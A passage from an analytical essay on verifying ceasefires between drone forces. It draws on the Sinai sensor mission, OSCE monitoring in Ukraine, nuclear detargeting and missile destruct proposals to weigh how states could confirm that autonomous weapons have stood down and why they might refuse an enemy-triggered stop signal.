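These figures don't show that Israel cheated more, because the area the Americans watched touched the Israeli line but stopped about 8 kilometres short of the Egyptian one. An Israeli patrol that strayed over its line set off the sensors immediately, while an Egyptian patrol could stray over its own without coming within range. A monitor who covers one side more closely will find more violations there, even if both sides behave equally well.

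The unidentified aircraft are more relevant to drones. The mission was good at identifying the owners of road vehicles, which moved slowly and carried markings, but evidently less good at identifying the owners of aircraft. It therefore named nobody in nearly a quarter of all its reports, even though both governments were cooperating.

All 90 violations were minor, with no sign of hostile intent. GAO's *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981), a review by the US Congress's auditors, says that the parties corrected most of them quickly. On the mission's first day, for instance, its director found several prohibited weapons at the Israeli surveillance station, but they were gone when he returned three days later. The UN and the mission turned back convoys that arrived after the permitted hour. When Egypt's builders exceeded the limit on people entering the zone, the two governments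 agreed to raise the limit for both stations.

The Egyptian and Israeli commands also began to use the mission to warn each other of artillery practice and other exercises near the buffer zone, which the agreement had not required. The mission's sensors could then confirm that an exercise matched the description given in advance. North and South could use a similar channel before moving drones for maintenance or training.

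### Who ran it, and what it cost

Few of the staff watched for intruders. In 1978 the mission had 160 people, 138 employed by the contractor, E-Systems of Dallas, and 22 by the US government. Only 34 of the contractor's staff ran the watch stations and checked the sensors. The other 104 cooked, repaired vehicles, generated electricity and did the other work needed to keep the desert base running.

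Setting up the mission cost $21 million. Carter (1978) reported in *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission* that running it was expected to cost about a tenth less than the $12.2 million Congress had provided for fiscal 1978. Vannoni and Duggan put the total for the sensor system at $92.7 million, or about a million dollars for each violation reported. GAO's total of $103 million runs to April 1982, so it includes two years of inspections after the mission switched off the sensors. The United States also gave Egypt $13 million in technical help to begin building its surveillance station and gave the UN force $10 million in equipment, according to GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977).

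### Why it worked

Local conditions made monitoring easier. Tanks and supply trucks had to use the two passes to cross that part of the Sinai, so the monitors could concentrate on a few roads. The desert soil carried vibrations well, which suited the seismic sensors, and the mostly clear nights suited the night-vision equipment. There was little traffic, and most of it was announced in advance.

Egypt and Israel also trusted the people who ran the system. The mission used identical inspection procedures at the two surveillance stations, a practice it called symmetry. The director's family lived in Cairo and his deputy's in Jerusalem. When Congress asked whether citizens of other countries could take over some of the jobs, both governments refused because they thought the all-American staff was one reason for the mission's success. Egypt's foreign minister opposed the system at first but later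 praised it.

The CIA history gives most credit to Egypt and Israel's determination to honour the agreement while they negotiated further. Vannoni and Duggan call the monitoring, and the impartial role of the United States and the UN, major contributors to the peace treaty of March 1979. That may be right, but it could equally be that the monitors' work was easy because both governments wanted peace. Most of the evidence comes from the US government and one of its laboratories. Nobody tried to send an army through the passes, so the record shows only that the system could catch small intrusions, not whether it would have worked against a government that had decided to cheat.

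The treaty changed what needed monitoring, so the mission closed its sensor system in early 1980 and began inspecting military sites across two-thirds of the Sinai, an area 65 times as large. It used three helicopters and fewer people (137 in February 1981). Inspectors could cover this area because they visited sites periodically, whereas the sensors had watched the passes day and night. Periodic visits are enough to count tanks in a barracks, but they would miss a 20-minute attack.

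Vannoni and Duggan considered whether the same method could work in Korea, where nearly two million North Korean, South Korean and US troops face each other along a 255-kilometre line. In their hypothetical agreement, sensors would watch the demilitarised zone, which has ten main crossings that a large force with vehicles would have to use. But infantry could walk through the hills between the crossings. A neutral operator would also be hard to find, since the United States, which filled that role in the Sinai, is South Korea's ally.

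The Sinai mission used sensors successfully, and its official history predicted that they could cut the size of some peacekeeping forces by 50 to 75%. But most UN peacekeeping missions had still used no sensors by 2004, according to Dorn's *Blue sensors*.

### Watching a war in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia and Ukraine, sent its Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in March 2014. After fighting broke out in the east between the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed forces, the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 set out a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The mission's unarmed civilian monitors had to check both along a contact line of about 500 kilometres.

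The mission soon needed machines because it considered patrolling at night, when much of the shooting happened, too dangerous, and armed men often stopped its vehicles by day. After a vehicle hit a mine in April 2017, killing one member of a patrol, patrols kept to hard-surfaced roads.

*Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) describes the mission's drones, the first of which flew in October 2014. Patrols carried small quadcopters with a range of 3 to 5 kilometres in their cars, and mid-range drones could reach 15 to 30 kilometres. The long-range model, an unmanned helicopter with a range of 160 kilometres, was the only one with an infrared camera for night flights.

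By the end of 2019, the mission also had 24 ground-based camera systems, mostly on masts about six metres tall. They sent pictures by encrypted satellite link to a monitoring centre in Kyiv. There was about one system for every 20 kilometres of the contact line, but the mission grouped them at crossing points and places where fighting was frequent. Satellite images covered areas that neither patrols nor cameras could reach, and in 2017 the EU's satellite centre supplied 510 image products and analyses. Two acoustic sensors meant to locate gunfire had no clear success.

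The mission relied on the machines for much of its detection. Between July and September 2019, it used them to find weapons in areas from which the two sides had agreed to withdraw such weapons.

| Means | Share of weapons found |
|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 44% |
| Patrols | 34% |
| Small drones | 14% |
| Aerial and satellite images | 7% |
| Mid-range drones | 0.4% |

In the same three months, the mission recorded over 50,000 ceasefire violations, about 60% of them at night and mostly with technology. Global Observatory's *Human or Machine?* (2021) reports that technical systems were still recording most violations in 2021, when the mission had about 50 drones and 27 fixed cameras.

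### What do 50,000 violations mean?

These counts are hard to compare with the 90 in the Sinai, where a violation was usually a vehicle, aircraft or person in the wrong place. In Ukraine, a violation was usually an instance of firing, and a single day's report could list more than a hundred that monitors had heard but not seen.

Comparing years is also risky. By early November 2017 the mission had recorded more than 325,000 violations that year, or about 1,060 a day. In the summer of 2019 it recorded about 540 a day. The drop may well reflect less shooting, but the mission's equipment changed between the two dates. A new camera at a busy spot could raise the count even if shooting had not increased, and the loss of a drone could lower the number of weapons found.

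Interference also affected the results. In that quarter of 2019, 92% of the restrictions on the mission's movement occurred in areas outside government control, where it also found 80% of the weapons in violation. Because the monitors were most restricted there, the true share of violating weapons in those areas may have been higher than 80%.

### Shot down, jammed and blinded

There are no reports of attacks on the sensors in the Sinai. In Ukraine, people shot at or jammed the mission's drones almost twice a week in the early years, and in 2017 armed men seized a small drone at gunpoint. The attacks, along with slow contract negotiations, kept the long-range drones on the ground for more than 18 months.

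The long-range drones returned in March 2018 and came under fire again almost at once. In June, somebody launched surface-to-air missiles at one. Those few aircraft found almost half of the weapons in violation that summer, so each loss greatly reduced what the mission could see. It lost three to gunfire or jamming between October 2018 and April 2019. At first the contractor bore the loss of equipment, and the first supplier ended its contract because the risk was too great. Under later contracts, the mission and the supplier shared the risk. The long-range drones took up almost 17% of the mission's budget in 2016.

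The cameras were easier to protect but not safe. They needed generators because the electricity supply was unreliable, and people could blind them with spotlights or lasers. The mission attributed one such attack, in October 2017, to the separatist forces in Luhansk. The Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine* points out that a blinded camera still shows that somebody nearby doesn't want to be seen. This gives monitors a reason for suspicion but no record of a violation.

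In a ceasefire between drone forces, jamming aimed at weapons can also disable the monitors' drones, because both depend on the same kinds of radio and satellite signals. If South jammed the strait to stop northern drones, it could also blind a neutral observer and truthfully say that it had been defending itself.

### Seeing who fired

The mission had a mandate to establish and report facts. It could publish the time and place of an explosion, but it could not say which side had broken the ceasefire, even when its staff knew. Readers could often work this out, because monitors examined craters to find the direction a shell had come from, and a report that placed a howitzer in a named village also showed which side it belonged to.

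In August and October 2018, a long-range drone flown by the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission (SMM) filmed trucks using an unpaved road with no border post to cross between Russia and a part of Ukraine outside government control. One truck was carrying an armoured personnel carrier. The mission described the vehicles and the route and published footage, which drew more than 350,000 views. Alexander Hug, its former deputy chief, said that judging guilt was "not for the media and not for the OSCE SMM to assume".

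The mission avoided naming culprits because both sides had to let its monitors in, and assigning blame might have lost it access to one side of the line. Even the best drone pictures covered only part of the front, so it needed that access. Ukrainian journalists and civil society groups repeatedly asked for a more direct approach, but the states that controlled the mandate never changed it.

The mission also lacked the trust that the Americans had in the Sinai. At the end of 2019, 41 of its 766 monitoring officers were Russian. Critics alleged that members of Russia's security services had joined the mission, and a Ukrainian officer told Dorn that the parties might be secretly watching its drones' video. If so, a drone sent to check a ceasefire could have helped one army find the other's guns.

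Even honest staff struggled with the volume of information. On a normal day, the mission collected 50 to 60 patrol reports and the results of dozens of drone flights, and operators sometimes cut hundreds of clips of violations from the video. Dorn and Giardullo (2020) concluded that both the OSCE and the UN still needed strong systems for analysing this data and better ways to share it with the warring parties.

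### From a detection to a response

*Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes the OSCE operation as the largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring mission of its time. The mission oversaw the ceasefire until Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022. Verjee concludes that it failed to deter escalation, and points to the limits of its mandate, disagreements about what the mandate meant, and the mission's inability to attribute responsibility.

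The sensors recorded the shooting, found the weapons and filmed the trucks at the border, so it would be unfair to blame them for the failure. A clearer statement of who was responsible might have put more pressure on the offenders, but it probably could not have stopped a government prepared to invade. The Sinai mission had no power to stop anyone either, but its reports had an effect because Egypt and Israel both wanted to correct the mistakes it found.

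| | Sinai, 1976–1980 | Eastern Ukraine, 2014–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 620 square kilometres around two passes | A security zone of at least 15,000 square kilometres |
| Violations recorded | 90 in four years | More than 50,000 in three months of 2019 |
| Did the mission name the violator? | Yes, in 69 of the 90 cases | No, its mandate forbade it |
| Time to report | As little as five minutes | Daily public reports |
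| Usual response | The parties corrected the fault | The fighting continued |
| How it ended | A peace treaty | A Russian invasion |

Even the faster of these systems would be slow over the strait. In five minutes, a column of trucks driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres, while a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers nearly 17. An alert that took as long as those in the Sinai could reach the northern commander after the southern drone had struck. A daily report would be useful only as evidence in a later dispute.

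Geography would not help monitors at sea either, because they can't bury a cable in open water and drones don't have to use a mountain pass. The closest equivalent to a pass is the launchers on each shore, which stay in known places, so cameras and seismic sensors could monitor them for take-offs. Drones already on patrol would be harder to follow, and monitors in the Sinai had the most trouble identifying aircraft. Egypt and Israel could tolerate 19 unexplained flights, but two governments that had just stopped a battle between drones might treat the first unidentified flight as an attack.

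## How could one side tell that the other's machines had really stood down?

Suppose the stop order has gone out over the strait, and northern radar shows a southern drone circling 10 kilometres from a northern ship. South may have programmed the drone to hold its fire until it receives a signed order to resume, to attack at 14:20, or to attack once the ship comes within 5 kilometres. The drone flies the same circle in all three cases, so the northern commander can't tell from its behaviour which mode its software is in or what would make it resume.

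| Visible sign | How North could detect it | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| No new launches | Cameras, satellites or radar watching the launchers | Some launchers may be hidden |
| Drones turn away | Radar | They can turn back |
| Targeting radars go off | Radio receivers | A drone can also aim with a camera |
| Nobody fires | Radar and infrared sensors | South may be waiting for a better moment |
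| Drones land at their bases | Cameras or satellites | They may be recharging for another attack |

The Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* (2025) points out that cloud and bad weather limit what satellites and observation drones can see. Signs that take longer to reverse give more assurance. A drone can switch its radar back on in a moment, and a software change may take only seconds to undo, but a drone that has landed on the southern shore needs half an hour to cross the strait again.

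### Ten seconds to aim again

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that the United States and Russia would stop targeting their strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May. According to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries.

Detargeting changed the missiles' settings but left them in place. Three of the four American types held no targeting information, and the older Minuteman III was aimed at open ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Mutual Detargeting*. It was harder to establish what Russia had done because the agreement did not provide for verification. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets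 in their memory. A single order from Moscow could restore those targets in ten seconds.

The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) summarises the case for the agreement. Supporters valued it as a symbol and argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. Blair agreed that an American missile launched by accident would land in the ocean, but said a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target.

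The same pledge gave more protection on one side than on the other because the missiles had different defaults. North and South would need to agree what a drone does after a fault or a restart. If it stays stopped until it receives a new order, an accident is less likely to restart the fighting. Neither side could check this from outside, but both would have reason to comply, since neither wants its own drones to attack by mistake.

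Leaders can also oversell a promise that cannot be verified. In the U.S. House debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Representative Weldon counted 130 occasions on which President Clinton had assured Americans that Russian missiles no longer threatened them. Weldon said the Defense Department had already told Congress that it could not verify the claim.

In May 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to another promise not to aim missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have meant much more, since inspectors can check whether a warhead is missing and the owner needs time to put it back.

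### Records and software checks

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) looked for a way to enforce a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software had no hidden autonomous mode, and thought states would find any attempt to do so far too intrusive. They proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead.

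When an operator orders an attack, the console saves a record of what the operator saw and did. It then computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the record. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores the hash with the time. The state keeps the record, and inspectors periodically collect the hashes. In a dispute, the state can produce the record and the inspectors can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. Another glass box on the weapon logs when it fires.

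For a stand-down, the box on the weapon matters most, because it could show whether a drone fired after the order. The hashes would expose almost nothing about tactics. But a very short entry, such as "drone 412, 14:05, no shot", would need a random number added before hashing, or North could hash every likely entry and see which one matched.

The evidence would become available only at the next inspection, perhaps weeks later. South could also fly drones without boxes, feed a box false data before it computes the hash, or claim that the drone in question had sunk. A blank log might mean that the drone never fired or that the box was broken. Numbered entries every second would reveal a gap but not its cause. Gubrud and Altmann call their design a conceptual sketch and report no prototype.

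Remote attestation, in which a device proves which program it is running, could let North check South's drone during the ceasefire. North sends the drone a random number. A protected chip on the drone hashes the program in memory and signs the hash together with the number, using a key that never leaves the chip. North checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. The random number prevents South from replaying an old response.

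A reply with a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature takes 7.7 seconds at 100 bits a second, so 1,000 drones answering in turn would need just over two hours. Each drone would reveal its position by transmitting. A matching hash also means little unless somebody has read the program, which contains the drone's methods for choosing targets. South might let a neutral laboratory read it and give North only the hash.

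Even then, South could load a different program a second after the check, or connect the weapon to another computer that the chip doesn't examine. South could also leave the approved program in place but schedule an attack for 14:20 in a timetable stored elsewhere. A stricter method, control-flow attestation, also reports the path a program takes as it runs, but it can conflict with real-time operations. *ISC-FLAT* (2023) addresses this problem.

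Each side would also need to check the equipment it uses to verify a stand-down. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons, inspectors mainly tested whether their neutron detectors responded to a known source. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that they did little to look for tampering in the detectors' software, and calls the authentication of such equipment an open problem in arms control.

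### Locking the drones away

Physical measures work without either side reading the other's software. The two sides could store their drones in containers with numbered seals that break when the containers are opened. An intact seal shows that the drone has stayed inside since the last inspection. However, this method reveals where the drones are stored, which an enemy could later bomb, and it takes at least as long as the drones need to fly home and an inspector needs to arrive.

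South could cheat by sealing dummies in the containers and hiding the real drones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 containers held dummies. Inspectors who opened 50 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one dummy, and opening 100 would raise this to about 88%. Sampling the containers would not reveal drones that South had never declared.

Removing the batteries or warheads delays South even if it decides to cheat. If a crew needs five minutes to refit a battery, 20 crews need more than four hours to prepare 1,000 drones, though 120 would be ready after half an hour. Inspectors would have to count the removed parts and store them elsewhere, and South could still hide spares. Showing inspectors the warheads is more sensitive than showing them the batteries, because the warheads' design could help an enemy protect its ships.

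### What two drones each could see at Oleshky

The two sides could also watch each other directly. Ukraine and Russia tried this in 2026 during a local ceasefire at Oleshky, an occupied town near Kherson. Nearly 800 people were able to leave the town. A wider ceasefire that May had failed to stop the fighting (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*).

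The Oleshky ceasefire began on 27 October with no procedure for handling incidents. Each side soon cited intelligence that the other was moving troops and ammunition. The negotiators then let each side keep two drones in the air to collect video evidence, according to UA.News' *In Oleshky, during the ceasefire, the parties were allowed to spy*. Representatives from Ukraine, Russia and the United States also watched on site.

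Neither side reported a violation before the ceasefire ended on 1 November. The next day, Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia had used the pause to rotate soldiers, improve positions and bring up ammunition. *Russia exploits ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says* (Rushton, 2026) describes the drone footage broadcast to support this claim. The Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia thought there might have been some regrouping, but nothing that harmed Ukraine's positions.

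Boserup argues in *Two Monitors Watched Oleshky for Six Days and Found Nothing Wrong* that both statements could be true because the agreement banned shooting but not movement. But Channel 24 reports that the sides had agreed to ban vehicle movements during the evacuation. The video did not settle what counted as a breach. An agreement for the strait would have to state whether South may recharge, rearm or reposition its drones during a pause.

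Joint observation can show movements within minutes, but it also shows the enemy where units and defences are. A side can hide activity under netting or wait until the observers are elsewhere. Armies may also target the observing drones, as they did in eastern Ukraine, so *Enabling Peace*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, recommends agreed procedures for drones over a buffer zone.

### Fifteen alarms, five of them real

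Suppose North watches 1,000 southern flights, including drones on their way home, and five of the flights are violations. Suppose also that North's monitoring system catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flights.

violations flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

harmless flights flagged: 995 × 0.01 = 9.95

The system raises about 15 alarms, and only a third are real. It is rarely wrong about any one flight, but harmless flights are so much more common that its few mistakes about them outnumber the real alarms. The American monitors in the Sinai likewise handled thousands of detections for every violation they reported.

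With 1,000 harmless flights a day, a 1% error rate produces a false alarm every 2.4 hours on average. If northern drones resumed fire automatically at the first alarm, they would be responding to a false alarm about two times in three. South would then detect a real attack, and a southern force with the same rule would fire back, so the pause would collapse even if South never cheated.

North could require confirmation from a different kind of sensor. If the two sensors make independent errors at the same rates, both flag about 4.5 of the five violations and only 0.1 harmless flights, so 98% of confirmed alarms are real. But automatic fire would still end a ceasefire that both sides were honouring after ten days on average, and sooner if fog or jamming caused errors in both sensors at once.

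### A fault, a missed order or a cheat?

Even a correct alarm doesn't show why a machine kept fighting. If a southern drone fires on a northern ship two minutes after the stop, jamming may have blocked the order, a software fault may have made the drone reject it, or South may have told the drone to carry on.

If the drone's authority to attack expires after ten minutes, a missed stand-down order can't explain an attack in the eleventh. Faults should affect scattered drones, so an attack by 20 drones on one valuable ship suggests a plan. But drones that missed the order may also be close together, if one jammer blocked it for all of them. South would find it harder to blame a missed order for new launches, because it can reach its launchers by cable.

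One side could disguise deliberate violations as technical failures. If both sides expect about 28 of 1,000 drones to miss the order, South could choose 20 to keep fighting and blame the jamming. Governments already dispute whether they received the terms of a ceasefire. When Russia was accused of breaking an energy ceasefire proposed by President Trump, the Kremlin said it had never received the details, according to *Kremlin Says It Cannot Break Trump’s Energy Ceasefire*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

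### A graded response

Under additional ceasefire measures agreed for eastern Ukraine in 2020 and published by the OSCE, forces could return fire against an offensive operation only if their leadership ordered it, and only after trying a joint coordination mechanism without success. That process would be too slow for a ship with a drone 18 seconds away. North would need to permit its weapons to fire on the attacker in defence, while people kept the decision to resume the wider battle.

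Slower steps could be based on a proposal by Wahidullah Noorzai, a writer on military strategy whom Boserup quotes. He wants a preliminary assessment within six hours, a formal finding within 24 hours where the evidence allows, and consequences agreed in advance. Suspicion alone would never justify renewed fire. The scheme below combines these ideas with illustrative limits for the strait.

| What North knows | Time limit | Response |
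|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 10 seconds | Check it with a different sensor; the other drones hold their fire |
| One confirmed attack | 60 seconds | The target may defend itself; North asks South to recall the drone |
| South doesn't recall it, or it attacks after its authority should have expired | 10 minutes | Either side may shoot that drone down |
| Three confirmed attacks within a day, or a mass launch towards the north | None | A commander may order return fire in that area |
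| Any confirmed attack | 6 hours, then 24 | A joint commission issues a preliminary and then a formal finding |

With the two independent sensors described above, the chance of three false confirmations among 1,000 harmless flights is about one in 6,500. But a threshold of three would let South make two attacks a day without triggering a wider response. Self-defence would limit the damage, and identifying South as the attacker would make the tactic less attractive. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* argues that unclear attribution encourages cheating, and recommends a joint commission where the two militaries can deal with minor breaches directly.

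If North shot down a stray drone, it would also have to tell South at once, or South's sensors might record the interception as a new attack.

### Minutes and months

During a pause of a few minutes, North can check only how the other side's machines behave. No inspector can reach a drone over the water, and attesting the software of the whole force would take longer than the pause. Distance offers some protection whatever the software contains, because warning time grows as the two forces withdraw.

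If the ceasefire lasts for days, the drones can land, and inspectors can count them, seal their containers and remove the batteries. Over months, inspectors can collect engagement records and compare them with radar tracks. The agreement would have to make these inspections routine, because states may hesitate to use a right to inspect that is reserved for emergencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but nobody has ever conducted one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

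Time is less helpful for detecting hidden software. Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state secretly developing powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale tests, which are hard to conceal. But a rule telling existing drones to resume at 14:20 needs almost no testing, and South could add it the night before.

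## Why would a state refuse to build in a stop signal its enemy can send?

Inspectors can check a stand-down only if both governments have already put a receiver for the signal into their weapons. A government could want peace and still refuse to install one, because the receiver would give its enemy some power over its forces in every later war, including one the enemy started.

Suppose South has attacked first, and 300 northern drones are now two minutes from the southern launchers. South sends a valid stop order, both forces obey it, and South keeps its launchers. South has saved them by picking the moment when a pause helped it most, without forging a message or leaving any drones fighting.

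One failure could also halt North's whole force. Armies expect some weapons to break down. If each of North's 1,000 drones has an independent 1% chance of a fault, North loses about ten of them and fights on with the rest. If there is instead a 1% chance that South has stolen the key that signs stop orders, or found a flaw in the software that checks them, North loses either no drones or all 1,000. The average loss is ten drones in both cases, but only the second can leave North defenceless.

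*The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) describes US defence officials considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems to disable the missiles before launch. A receiver that reads messages from the enemy would be an obvious target for such an attack.

The signal also puts the side with more autonomous weapons at a disadvantage. If South had 200 drones and relied on crewed aircraft and boats for everything else, a stop order would halt all 1,000 northern drones but only 200 southern ones. The southern government could tell its crews to stop too, but no device would force them to obey.

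Commanders would object that they could no longer count on their weapons. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), which covers a Pentagon review of nuclear safeguards, states that any system for controlling nuclear weapons must both prevent unauthorised use and carry out authorised orders reliably and on time. A stop signal helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. It could also weaken deterrence, since South would have less to fear from a northern counter-attack if it thought it could switch the attack off.

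A state might also refuse because of politics at home. An opposition leader could say that the government had given the enemy a button to turn off the country's weapons, and voters would understand at once. The government would have to answer by explaining signatures, time limits and software that it could not fully publish.

### When would the signal be worth the risk?

A simple model shows how these objections weigh against the benefit. Let q be the chance that the signal averts an accidental war during the weapons' service life, and B the gain from averting it. Let s be the chance that the enemy exploits the signal in the same period, and L the loss if it does. The state should install the signal only if:

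qB > sL

Suppose q is 2%, B is 100 and L is 20, in any unit of harm. The expected gain is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the expected loss is 20 × s. The gain exceeds the loss only if s is below 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has data from which to estimate q or s. The answer is also very sensitive to the guess for q. The signal is worth including only if s is below 2.5% when q is 0.5%, but that limit rises to 25% when q is 5%.

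The enemy would choose when to exploit the signal, so L should reflect the worst moment rather than an average one. If a halt at that moment could lose the war, L might be as large as B. The signal would then be worth having only if the enemy were less likely to exploit it than the signal was to avert a war, which here means s must be below 2%.

If there is also a 3% chance that the receiver halts the force by mistake, with the same loss of 20, the expected gain falls from 2 to 1.4, and s must now stay below 7%.

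The two governments may also disagree about the odds. In this example, both accept that B is 100 and L is 20.

| Government | Its estimate of q | Its estimate of s | qB | sL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2% | 5% | 2 | 1 | Install |
| South | 1% | 8% | 1 | 1.6 | Refuse |

South's refusal also decides the matter for North, which can't tell why South refused. South may be planning an attack, or it may just be more worried about hackers.

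### Nuclear missiles that nobody can recall

The nearest historical debate concerns a device that would let a country destroy its own nuclear missile in flight. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that safety officers could already blow up a test missile that went off course, and that one had destroyed the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger by remote control after the shuttle exploded. Armed missiles had no such device, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that, after an accidental launch, the owner would make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it.

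Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a system in which satellites or radar would detect an unauthorised launch and officials would decide whether to abort it. A satellite would then relay a destruct code to the missile, using a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. He thought that quietly disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the country under threat would have to see proof. A conventional explosion might be faked, so he considered setting off the warhead at very low power high above the Earth, where other countries' satellites could detect the X-rays.

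Frankel's main concern was that an enemy might obtain the code and destroy missiles that the president had meant to launch. The code would be a random 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing it. Theft was the greater danger, so he suggested splitting each code between centres and keeping the codes in several places, so that a spy at one of them could affect only part of the force.

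Even that might not satisfy a president. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". To address this, Frankel proposed a second code that would turn the destruct device off. Officers would send it once the president had irrevocably decided on war. Nothing could then switch the device back on remotely, so a stolen destruct code would be useless.

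A similar off switch would protect North in a deliberate war but defeat the purpose of a mutual signal in an accidental one. Northern officers who mistook a stray shot for an invasion would turn off their receivers just when they needed them. South would have no way of knowing the receivers were off, and might stop its own drones expecting North's to stop too.

The military had rejected the basic idea long before Frankel wrote. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. Power said a recall or self-destruct device "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon. His command feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up every missile in flight.

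Retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted thought the extra equipment would make missiles more complicated and less reliable. They still preferred the equipment to locks that would prevent a launch, because a captain's responsibility ends once the missile has gone.

Frankel also addressed the worry that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles intending to abort them later, but he considered this unrealistic. The risk may be greater with drones, since a government that trusted the stop signal to end any skirmish might send its patrols closer to the enemy's coast.

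According to NTI, a study group for the Pentagon's 1992 review considered post-launch destruct devices for land-based and submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombs. One of its five options was labelled "bi-national". The name suggests some role for a second country, which would make it the closest official precedent for a mutual stop signal. But much of the review is still secret, and the public summary does not define the term. It might mean that Moscow would have held part of a code, or only that both countries would have installed the same equipment.

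Little is public about what the committee recommended on destruct devices. The idea came back in 2001, when former senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries fit them to their missiles, according to Cole (2001). Nunn expected them to be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against an unauthorised launch. Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that missiles still could not be recalled, and that governments had chosen this deliberately.

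Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, think the old fear is out of date. They would give each missile a one-way radio link and load its codes just before launch. An abort order could be short enough for a channel as slow as the GPS signal, which carries about 50 bits a second. Modern cryptography makes such an order very hard to forge, but they report no test of their scheme. As they acknowledge, it also assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, and cryptography can't stop an officer from handing over a code.

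The United States isn't known to have adopted Frankel's or Nunn's proposals, even though they would have let only a missile's owner stop it. That is strong evidence that a military might reject a stop signal its enemy could send. The evidence is weaker for drones, because deterrence depends entirely on a few hundred nuclear missiles, while an army can lose some of its drones to a false order and keep fighting.

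### Locks that only the owner can open

The United States has accepted controls that work before launch. In the 1960s, it began fitting nuclear weapons overseas with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent someone who has a weapon from using it without the code.

Senior generals resented President Kennedy's order for the locks because they thought he distrusted them. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, he was worried about the countries where the weapons were based, and about enemy troops overrunning the bases. The generals came to accept the locks partly because, in a crisis, they could spread their weapons over more sites without losing control of them.

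The Navy held out much longer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), it argued that extra controls were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence. The Naval Submarine League, an association of American submariners, published an article complaining that supporters of the locks didn't understand "special trust and confidence", the words with which a president commissions an officer. Submarines received coded controls in 1996 or 1997, according to NTI, more than 30 years after Kennedy's order.

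A force can also install a control and then disable it. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer who told Congress about Russia's detargeting, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes in its Minuteman silos to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The story is often told about permissive action links, but Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair had confused those locks with a separate kind of launch control. Whichever device was involved, a stand-down signal could create the same temptation. Northern officers who disliked the stop receiver could leave it in place and change one setting so that it rejected every order.

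The enemy has no control over any of these locks. They guard against thieves, allies and disobedient officers, and the president's own chain of command keeps the codes. Their history shows that armed forces can come to accept a device that may stop their weapons from working, particularly if they get something in return, but not that they would accept one the enemy could trigger.

### Kill switches in weapons sold abroad

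Arms exporters face a related problem, because a weapon they sell may later be used against them or their allies. In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, Zittrain (2014) asked why a stolen tank should be easier to use than a stolen iPhone, which its owner can disable remotely.

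Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, preferred that a tank or missile stop working on a certain date unless a satellite renewed its authorization with a coded signal. The renewals would arrive routinely until somebody reported the weapon stolen. Asked in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* what infrastructure this would need, he pointed out that remotely piloted drones already communicate with bases thousands of miles away.

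His essay in Scientific American considers three possible holders of the switch.

| Who holds the switch | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The army that bought the weapon | Disable equipment that an enemy has captured | An enemy might hack it |
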